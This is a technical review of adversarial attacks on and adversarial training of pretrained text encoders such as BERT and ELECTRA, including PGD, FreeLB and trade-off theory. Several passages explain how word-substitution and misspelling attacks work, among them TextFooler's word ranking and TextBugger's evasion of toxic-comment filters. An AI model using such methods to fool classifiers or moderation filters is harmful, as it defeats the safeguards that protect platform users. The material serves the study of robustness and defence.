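# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in pretrained text encoders, and the effect of added training objectives

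## Text encoders, attacks on them and adversarial training

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), rather than generating new text. Examples include BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. A small added layer uses the vectors to classify or score the text, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Adversarial training aims to make such classifiers harder to mislead. An algorithm perturbs each training input to raise the model's error, and the model then trains on the perturbed input. This often lowers accuracy on unaltered text, and training can converge slowly or fail to converge, though some researchers report improvements in both accuracy and convergence.

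One film review shows the weakness the method is meant to repair. The review calls a film "far less funny than the original", and a sentiment classifier correctly marks it as negative. When an attack program replaces "less" with "smaller", classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa mark the review as positive, though people still read it as negative despite the poor English. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) contains several thousand examples of this kind.

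Encoders remain in wide use in 2026. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) lists their uses as classification, recognizing names in text, re-ranking search results, and retrieval, where an encoder finds documents that a generative model uses to compose an answer. In retrieval systems, the encoder runs on every document and every query, so a small, fast model is very useful. Filtering abusive comments is also a classification task, and some people have a motive to attack the filter. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) got toxic comments past several classifiers by misspelling or replacing a few words.

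### How an encoder becomes a classifier

An encoder first looks up each token's embedding in a table, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The network adds information about position and passes the result through a stack of transformer layers, which mix information between tokens. For an input $x=[x_1,\dots,x_n]$, the output is a list of vectors $h(x)=[h_1,\dots,h_n]$ in which each $h_t$ depends on the whole text. The word "original" has one embedding but gets different output vectors in "an original film" and "worse than the original".

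Text encoders are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of unlabelled text. The second, fine-tuning, adds a small classifier (often a single linear layer) to the pretrained encoder, now called the backbone, and trains the two together on labelled examples of one task. Most adversarial training of encoders happens during fine-tuning.

BERT is pretrained with masked language modelling (MLM), a fill-in-the-blanks task. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A program picks 15% of the tokens, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The encoder then predicts the original token at each picked position. The other 85% of the tokens serve as context and don't contribute to the prediction error.

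Replaced-token detection (RTD) changes the task so that every token counts. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, train two networks side by side. The generator, a small encoder, does ordinary MLM. A program then fills the masked positions with tokens sampled from the generator's predictions, and the discriminator, a larger encoder, outputs for each token the probability that it is original. Suppose the text is "the plot was thin", the program masks "thin" and the generator supplies "weak". The correct labels are then original, original, original, replaced. If the generator happens to supply "thin", that token counts as original. The joint objective is

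$$\min_{\theta_G,\theta_D}\ \sum_{x}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x,\theta_G)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}}(x,\theta_D),$$

where $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the weights of the two networks, $\lambda$ sets their balance, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}}$ sums a yes-or-no classification loss over all $n$ tokens. After pretraining the developers throw the generator away and keep the discriminator as the backbone.

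In a passage of 100 tokens, MLM computes a loss at about 15 positions and RTD at all 100. Clark and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing models of BERT-base size on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. ELECTRA, which uses RTD on every token, scored 85.0. When they computed the discriminator's loss only on the masked 15%, the score fell to 82.4, hardly better than BERT's 82.2. A variant of MLM that predicts every token scored 84.3, so most of ELECTRA's advantage comes from training on every token and a smaller part from the detection task itself.

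RTD is not adversarial training, although it resembles a contest between two networks. The generator is trained to predict the original word, not to fool the discriminator. Clark and colleagues also tried training the generator to fool the discriminator, but it was less accurate at MLM (58% against 65%) and the resulting discriminator did worse on downstream tasks. The replacements in RTD are plausible words, chosen without regard to whether they would change a sentiment label.

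DeBERTaV3 combines RTD with the DeBERTa architecture, which handles a token's content and position separately. Shtopko and colleagues cite a GLUE score of 88.1 for its base version, compared with 84.7 for BERT-base. On a retrieval benchmark, however, DeBERTaV3 scores 20.2 and BERT scores 38.9. They attribute the low retrieval score to RTD, which requires one bit of information per token, so the last layer can discard a word's identity once it has determined whether the word belongs there. Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, consider the same objective useful against attacks because it trains the discriminator to tell similar words apart. Their explanation is a reasonable guess that needs testing.

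### Attacks that change words

A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms or other plausible words until the model's answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the model's outputs. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to rank the words by how much the prediction depends on them. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries synonyms of the same part of speech and keeps only those that leave the sentence similar enough to the original on an automatic measure.

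Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 short film reviews. It changed about one word in six and queried the model 166 times per review on average, and BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on finding the few words that affect the prediction most.

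TextBugger mixes substitutions with misspellings. A misspelt word may be missing from the model's vocabulary, in which case the classifier loses the word's information, while a human reader barely slows down. According to Li and colleagues, people correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts. BAE, which Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan published in 2020, belongs to a family of attacks that, according to Wang and colleagues, take candidate words from BERT's own masked language modelling. The replacements fit the sentence but may change its meaning, because words such as "good" and "bad" fit most of the same blanks. Researchers disagree about how often attacks of all these kinds change the text's true label as well as the classifier's prediction.

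AdvGLUE, the benchmark with the film review above, is an attempt to control for this. Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions and three tasks about whether one sentence follows from, or answers, another. They aimed the automatic word-level attacks at three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) and kept an example only if all three misclassified it. They also dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in if at least four of them chose the original label. For most attacks, this filtering removed more than 85% of the examples, mostly at the automatic stage.

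Wang and colleagues did not apply the filter to human-written items from earlier datasets or to distractions, such as a random web address added to a question, because they took both to be valid already. The test set has 4,978 examples and is hidden from developers, who submit models for scoring. A smaller development set is public.

Undefended models do badly on it. The earlier, MLM-trained version of DeBERTa-large had the best average, 60.86, compared with 92.67 on ordinary GLUE. ELECTRA-large scored 41.69, well below RoBERTa-large at 50.21, even though RoBERTa was one of the models the attacks had targeted. This is a reason not to take Zhao and Mao's idea about RTD for granted, but it doesn't refute the idea, because the two models differ in more than their pretraining task.

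### Adversarial training in the embedding space

The most direct defence is adversarial augmentation, which runs an attack on the training set and adds the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Jin and colleagues did this for film reviews and raised BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. But the attack needs 166 queries per review, or about 1.5 million for one pass over their 9,000 training reviews, and the altered texts become less effective at fooling the model as it changes.

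Adversarial training in the narrower sense builds the attack into the objective. In the form that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a text and $y$ its correct label, $X$ is the matrix of the text's token embeddings, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ is a matrix of the same shape as $X$, with a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

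The perturbation goes into the embeddings because text is discrete, and a program can't change a word by one per cent as it can a pixel's brightness. Embeddings are continuous, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them and move them in the direction that increases the loss. Zhu and colleagues give another reason: there is no reliable automatic way to swap words while preserving the label, since a word's meaning depends on its context. A small enough change to the embeddings should preserve the label, although this is an assumption that no human reader can check.

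Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to carry out the inner maximisation. One step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right),\qquad g_t=\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big).$$

The program runs the perturbed embeddings through the model, backpropagates to get the gradient $g_t$, and moves the perturbation a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then shrinks the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. For sentiment classification, Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the current perturbation is $(0.50,\,0.30)$ and the gradient is $(3,\,4)$. The gradient has length 5, so the step is $0.1\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.06,\,0.08)$ and the new perturbation is $(0.56,\,0.38)$. Its length is 0.68, so the projection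 scales it down to 0.6, which gives roughly $(0.50,\,0.34)$.

After $K$ such steps PGD training updates the weights once, using the loss at the last perturbation. All the earlier passes through the network served only to find that point. FreeLB puts them to use. At each step it also collects the gradient for the weights, which comes almost free with the gradient for the embeddings, and at the end it updates the weights with the average. Its objective is approximately

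$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations within reach after $t$ steps from a random starting point and inside the overall limit. PGD trains on the strongest perturbation it found, and FreeLB on a range from weak to stronger. With the two steps that Zhu and colleagues used for sentiment, half of FreeLB's loss comes from the random start, before any uphill move. FreeLB is a milder treatment than PGD with the same settings, which matters for any comparison of what the two do to accuracy.

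FreeLB is also faster than PGD in practice. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) timed the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on film-review sentences with five adversarial steps. PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and FreeLB took 2.6 times as long.

In both procedures, the training perturbations differ from those in real attacks. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach points that don't correspond to any word. This is true only if the permitted region also contains the embeddings of the substitute words. A real substitution replaces one word's embedding with another's, which may lie far outside that region, and a typo can split one token into several, which no perturbation of a fixed-size matrix can reproduce. Zhao and Mao, like Wang and Lin, see this mismatch as one reason embedding-space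 methods have had limited success against word-level attacks.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, which some papers call accuracy under attack, is the share it classifies correctly after an attack alters them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one.

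Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly before an attack and 130 correctly after it. Its clean accuracy is 92.0% and its robust accuracy is 13.0%. The attack changed 790 correct answers to wrong ones. The attack success rate usually excludes the 80 reviews that were already wrong without the attack, so it is 790/920, or 85.9%. Dividing by all 1,000 reviews would give 79.0%.

Papers do not always make clear whether an attack's success rate is a share of all examples or only of those the model classified correctly before the attack. Jin and colleagues describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which could mean either. Their results show that they use only the originally correct examples. In one experiment accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, and the 95.8% success rate they report is the drop of 80.8 points divided by 84.3.

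The attack success rate can also make a weak model look better than it is. If a second model classifies only 800 reviews correctly before the attack and 130 after it, like the first model, its attack success rate is 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for the first. The second model has the lower rate only because it is less accurate on ordinary text. When studying a trade-off, it is therefore safer to report clean and robust accuracy together than to report the success rate alone.

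### When robustness costs accuracy, and whether added objectives help

Research on image classifiers suggests that making a model more robust lowers its clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of as much as 10% and 15% on two standard image collections. In their own experiments on text, however, fine-tuning BERT-base with FreeLB raised its GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4. Liu and colleagues likewise report gains in both clean performance and robustness after adversarial pretraining.

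In Wang and Lin's benchmark, PGD training had opposite effects on two models tested on the same set of film reviews. It raised BERT's clean accuracy from 85.55% to 85.93% and its robust accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 12.85%. It lowered DeBERTaV3's clean accuracy from 90.71% to 89.21% and its robust accuracy from 9.94% to 5.35%. A fixed trade-off between the two accuracies cannot explain these results, because both moved in the same direction in each model. The question is when improving robustness lowers clean accuracy.

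A further question is whether extra training objectives make matters better or worse. An auxiliary objective is a loss added to the task loss and the adversarial loss, so that the model minimises something like

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ as weights. Zhao and Mao, for example, bring a relative of RTD into fine-tuning and have the model mark which tokens an attack has replaced. The attraction is the one that RTD has in pretraining: a sentiment label gives one signal per review, and a detection loss gives one per token.

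There are also reasons for doubt. Adversarial fine-tuning is already fragile, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments one of five PGD runs on a sentence-similarity task failed to converge. Training a discriminator to detect replaced words can also fail. When Clark and colleagues trained the generator first and then trained a discriminator from scratch against it, the discriminator sometimes learned only to predict the more common label, perhaps because the replacements were too good for an untrained discriminator to detect. An added loss may stabilize the training of the weights it shares with the classifier, or it may make those weights less useful for classification.

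## What theory says about accuracy and robustness

Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness must lower clean accuracy, mostly because they assume different things about the data. Almost all of their work concerns images or simple artificial data, so applying it to text takes some care.

### Two parts of robust error

A classifier can fail on an attacked example in two ways. It may have been wrong before the attack, or it may have been right but so close to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, that the attack could push the example across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express this as

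$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of examples that the model gets right but that lie within the attack's reach of the boundary. Take the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, with 920 correct answers before the attack and 130 after it. The natural error is 8%, the boundary error is 79% and the robust error is 87%. (A real attack may miss some examples within its reach, so the true boundary error could be higher.)

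This equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't establish a trade-off. A trade-off requires that lowering one term raises the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example where this happens. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive at intervals of $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.1$, numbers between 0 and 0.1 are negative, those between 0.1 and 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that follows this pattern has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move each number by 0.1 can always reach one with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

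But the attack in this example changes the true label. Moving 0.15 to 0.25 turns a positive input into a negative one, and the first classifier labels both correctly. Its robust error is 100% only because robust error is measured against the original label, even after the input changes. Small pixel changes rarely alter what a picture shows, but changing a word can easily alter what a sentence means.

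Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ gives a score whose sign is the predicted label, $Y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), and $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the outputs on a clean input and its perturbed version and does not use the correct label. In the toy example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that follows the pattern, and a very small $\lambda$ to the one that always answers "positive".

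### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a less artificial conflict between accuracy and robustness. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

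Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so it has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses this average is correct 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

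Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$. For a positive example, the expected value of the average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature still has 95% accuracy, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

No classifier can avoid this trade-off, because after the attack the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An input whose reliable feature is positive and whose weak features point to negative could be a positive example under attack or an unaltered negative example whose reliable feature is wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked positives and the second kind 5% of clean negatives, and the classifier has to give both the same label. Following the weak features gains 5 points of clean accuracy and loses 95 points of robust accuracy,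 a ratio of 19 to 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove in general that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\gamma$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\gamma$. With $p=0.95$, clean accuracy of 96% allows robust accuracy of at most 76%, and clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19%.

More training data would not resolve the conflict, because it comes from the data distribution. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can also persist with unlimited data in transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. These models use examples in their input to classify random vectors, so the result applies to text encoders only by analogy.

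Tsipras and colleagues also found that, in image experiments with few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew. They suggest that adversarial training works like extra data when there are too few examples to learn a good classifier.

Fine-tuning sets for text can be small, so this might explain some of the gains with encoders. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa-large, FreeLB added 2.5 points on RTE, one of the smallest GLUE tasks, and 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples. The comparison is only suggestive because RTE scores also vary much more from run to run.

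### Well-separated classes

A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes lie far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that, for such data, some classifier labels every example correctly and gives the same label under every perturbation of length up to $r$.

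The proof constructs a classifier that chooses the class closest to the input, where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest possible example. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$. The input is then still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

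Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the pixel value where they differ most, while attacks usually change pixel values by at most 0.031. A perfect classifier could therefore resist attacks more than three times as strong. The classes in the other three collections are also separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. The classes in the data of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the weak features follow normal distributions, which have no limits, so any set of weak feature values can come from either class.

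The theorem guarantees that a good classifier exists, but training may not find it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy from 93.81% to 83.51%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly and about 93% of them under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 43.51%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is poor generalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave them some improvement. On photographs of house numbers, it raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%.

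Fine-tuning of encoders such as RoBERTa already includes dropout, so they already get some of this remedy's benefit. Zhu and colleagues had to adapt FreeLB to dropout by keeping the same units switched off during all the steps on an example, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

### A cost that comes from too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that robust training can lower accuracy even if a perfectly accurate and fully robust model exists and every training label is correct. They study linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the learner uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

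To put numbers on their three-feature example, let the true coefficients be $(2,0,2)$, and let the only training example be $(0,0,1)$, with target 2. The smallest exact fit is $(0,0,2)$. Now add a perturbed version of the example, $(1,1,0)$. Its true target is also 2, so the perturbation preserves the label. The first two coefficients must now sum to 2, and the smallest fit is $(1,1,2)$. The first coefficient has moved from 0 to 1, closer to its true value of 2, but the second, which happened to be correct at 0, has also moved to 1.

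Whether this helps depends on how large each feature tends to be in the test data. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the first has a mean square of 1. If the second also has a mean square of 1, the expected squared error falls from $2^2=4$ to $1^2+1^2=2$. If the second has a mean square of 9, the error rises from 4 to $1^2+9\times1^2=10$. The extra example is correct in both cases, but in the second case the learner's bias toward small coefficients puts error on the second feature, where it adds more to the expected squared error.

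More labelled data would determine more of the coefficients. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. This seems to conflict with what Tsipras and colleagues observed, but both may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a model by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the loss of accuracy from weak perturbations first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. If the perturbations are strong enough to change the true target, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

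Robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, can also help. A developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on the original labelled inputs and the newly labelled ones, with both clean and adversarial losses. In the linear case, this selects, among the models that satisfy the robustness constraint, the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example above, with a mean square of 9 for the second feature, the result is $(1.8,\,0.2,\,2)$. Its error is $0.2^2+9\times0.2^2=0.4$, far below both 4 and 10.

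Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method's clean error never exceeds the ordinary model's and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes a linear relation without noise, unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that preserve the label. With neural networks, the method reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not always eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5% and clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

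The theorem doesn't cover the large amount of unlabelled text that encoders see in pretraining. Robust self-training needs unlabelled examples from the task itself and a model's predictions for them, and neither MLM nor RTD provides those predictions.

### Which assumptions hold for text

Raghunathan and colleagues list synonym replacement among the perturbations that leave the label unchanged, but this is only roughly true. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), which also uses synonym swaps, cites human evaluations in which most but not all altered texts kept their meaning and label.

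If an attack changes the true label of 5% of the reviews but they are still scored against their old labels, a model that classifies every review correctly will reach at most 95% robust accuracy. Training on such reviews with their old labels also teaches the model wrong answers. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, suspect that this is why training on texts with substituted words lowered clean accuracy in their comparison.

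Separation depends on what counts as a small change. The proof by Yang and colleagues holds for any measure of distance, including the number of swapped words. If any word may replace any other, film reviews are not separated, because "more funny than the original" and "less funny than the original" differ by one word. Restricting the attack to near-synonyms helps, but an attacker might still turn both "a decent film" and "a mediocre film" into "a passable film". No classifier can then give both reviews their original labels.

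If every token has its own embedding, different texts of the same length are always some distance apart in the embedding space. The classes are therefore separated for a small enough $\epsilon$, provided that no text has two labels. Whether the values used in practice are small enough has to be measured, and Yang and colleagues measured only images. The distances can also change during training. FreeLB updates the embedding table along with the other weights and does not normalise the embeddings, so training could in principle move the embeddings further apart while $\epsilon$ stays the same.

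The argument of Tsipras and colleagues plausibly describes some of what happens in text, since a review may contain one decisive word and many faint hints in its style and subject. But their attacker can shift every feature at once, whereas TextFooler changed only about one word in six. Attacks on embeddings can reach every token, but PGD and FreeLB limit the total length of the perturbation rather than the change in each number. In the example with 10,000 weak features, shifting each by 0.06 takes a perturbation of length $0.06\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=6$, while one only slightly longer than 1 is enough to reverse the sign of the reliable feature. The reliable feature is therefore easier to attack under this limit, so the theorem doesn't carry over to embedding-space training without further assumptions about the size of the features.

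### The adversarial loss as clean loss plus a penalty

A different line of theory examines the adversarial loss itself and needs no assumption about how the classes are arranged. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings $X$,

$$L(X+\delta)\approx L(X)+\langle g,\delta\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_X L(X),$$

where $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one that points along the gradient raises the loss most, and it adds $\epsilon\|g\|$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this for other measures of length as well, each paired with its own measure of the gradient (its dual norm), and *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives the same result with a short proof. To a first approximation,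 then, adversarial training is ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input.

Bin Zhu's group, which is not the group behind FreeLB, extended the calculation to several steps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, leave out the projection and make each step proportional to the gradient. Write $X_t$ for the embeddings after $t$ steps, $g_{t-1}$ for the gradient at $X_{t-1}$, and $s_t=\alpha g_{t-1}$ for step number $t$. Then

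$$L(X_t)\approx L(X_{t-1})+\langle g_{t-1},s_t\rangle=L(X_{t-1})+\frac{1}{\alpha}\|s_t\|^2,$$

because $g_{t-1}=s_t/\alpha$. Applying this to each of the $k$ steps in turn gives the PGD loss:

$$L(X_k)\approx L(X_0)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|s_t\|^2.$$

FreeLB averages the losses at points along the attack's path. If these are the points after steps 1 to $k$, the first step contributes to all $k$ losses and the last step to only one, so step $t$ has weight $(k-t+1)/k$. If all the steps have the same length, each adds the same amount to the loss, so PGD's penalty is $k$ times that amount and FreeLB's is $(1+2+\dots+k)/k=(k+1)/2$ times that amount. The clean loss has weight 1 in both methods.

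This count of FreeLB's steps does not match the published algorithm. Zhu and colleagues average the losses at the starting point and after steps 1 to $k-1$, leaving out the final point, which makes the total weight $(k-1)/2$. The table compares the versions for $k=5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a gradient of length 0.5 at every point, so each step has length 0.05 and adds $0.05^2/0.1=0.025$ to the loss.

| Method | Weights of steps 1 to 5 | Total weight | Added to the loss |
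|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.125 |
| FreeLB, averaging after steps 1 to 5 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 3 | 0.075 |
| FreeLB as published | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 2 | 0.050 |

When the clean loss is 0.30, the penalty is 29% of the total loss for PGD and 14% for the published FreeLB. The correction strengthens Zhu, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that, with the same settings, PGD puts more weight on robustness than FreeLB. With two steps, the penalty is four times as large for PGD as for FreeLB.

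The expansion also shows the effect of adding the adversarial loss, with weight $\beta$, to the ordinary task loss. The adversarial loss already includes the clean loss, so the sum is about $(1+\beta)$ times the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the penalty. At $\beta=1$, the penalty has half the relative weight that it has in pure adversarial training. Raising $\beta$ brings this relative weight closer to its value in pure adversarial training but never above it. A higher relative weight requires a larger perturbation or a separate penalty.

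### How far the expansion holds

PGD and FreeLB, as Zhu and colleagues define them, divide the gradient by its length, so every step has length $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size. The formula with squared steps therefore does not describe these methods. Putting their steps into it gives a penalty of $k\alpha^2/\alpha=k\alpha$, which does not depend on the model's weights and so would have no effect on training.

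Repeating the derivation with normalised steps, $s_t=\alpha g_{t-1}/\|g_{t-1}\|$, gives instead

$$L(X_k)\approx L(X_0)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|g_{t-1}\|.$$

Each step now adds the step size times the length of the gradient to the loss, or 0.05 in the example. The relative weights of PGD and FreeLB stay the same if the gradient's length changes little from step to step. But normalised steps still add a noticeable penalty on examples that the model already classifies with confidence, where steps proportional to the gradient add almost none. On such an example, the gradient might have length 0.05. A proportional step then adds 0.00025 to the loss, and a normalised step adds 0.005, which is twenty times as much.

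Leaving out the projection matters less when there are few steps. FreeLB starts from a random perturbation with a typical length of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.35 for $\epsilon=0.6$. Two steps of 0.1 can increase that length to at most 0.55, so the projection rarely changes the perturbation. With many steps, the perturbation reaches the limit $\epsilon$, and the penalty stops growing in proportion to $k$.

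The approximation also requires small steps. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives the next term, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes with the input. If the loss has curvature $c$ in the direction of the step, this term is $\tfrac12\alpha^2c$, or $0.005c$ for a step of 0.1. It equals the first-order term at $c=10$ if the gradient has length 0.5, and at $c=1$ if the gradient has length 0.05. Gradients are small on examples the model already classifies well, so the approximation is weakest there.

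Zhu, Liu and colleagues checked their formula by plotting the approximate loss and the actual PGD loss during training on film-review sentences, and the two curves stayed close. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the first-order term dominated in their image experiments. Neither result shows that the formula works for perturbations large enough to make training fail, where the terms it leaves out should matter most.

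Zhu, Liu and colleagues also claim that the clean loss affects only clean accuracy and the penalty affects only robustness. This doesn't follow from the expansion, because both terms depend on the same weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the gradient penalty to Drucker and LeCun, who proposed it in 1991 to improve generalisation on ordinary data. The penalty may raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on whether the sensitivity it removes was useful.

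### What a consistency loss does to a coefficient

Altinisik and colleagues compare an adversarial loss with a consistency loss in the simplest possible model, $y=\theta x$ plus noise, with a single coefficient $\theta$. Their consistency loss compares the prediction at $x+\delta$ with the prediction at $x$. The two differ by $\theta\delta$, so the total loss over $n$ points is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+(\theta\delta)^2\Big].$$

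Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

$$\theta_{\text{cons}}=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+n\delta^2}=\theta_{\text{OLS}}\cdot\frac{m}{m+\delta^2},$$

where $\theta_{\text{OLS}}$ is the ordinary least-squares estimate and $m$ is the mean of the $x_i^2$. The sign of $\delta$ makes no difference, so the formula is also exact for an attacker who picks the worst shift of size $\delta$ for each point. The coefficient always shrinks towards zero, because a model that ignores its input is perfectly consistent.

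Take four points without noise, $x=-2,-1,1,2$ and $y=-1,-0.5,0.5,1$, and let $\delta=1$. Least squares gives 0.5. Here $m=2.5$, so the consistency loss gives $0.5\times2.5/3.5=0.357$.

For the adversarial loss, Altinisik and colleagues add $(\theta(x_i+\delta)-y_i)^2$ to the ordinary loss and assume the same shift for every point, which gives a best coefficient of 0.417. A real attacker would choose the direction separately for each point, and the best coefficient for these points would then be 0.5. A smaller coefficient would reduce the effect of the shift but introduce prediction errors that the attacker's shift would add to. The total loss is 1.00 at 0.5 and 1.13 at 0.45. Noise in $y$ would bring back some shrinkage. The consistency term behaves differently because it depends only on the model's own predictions, whereas the adversarial loss compares them with the label.

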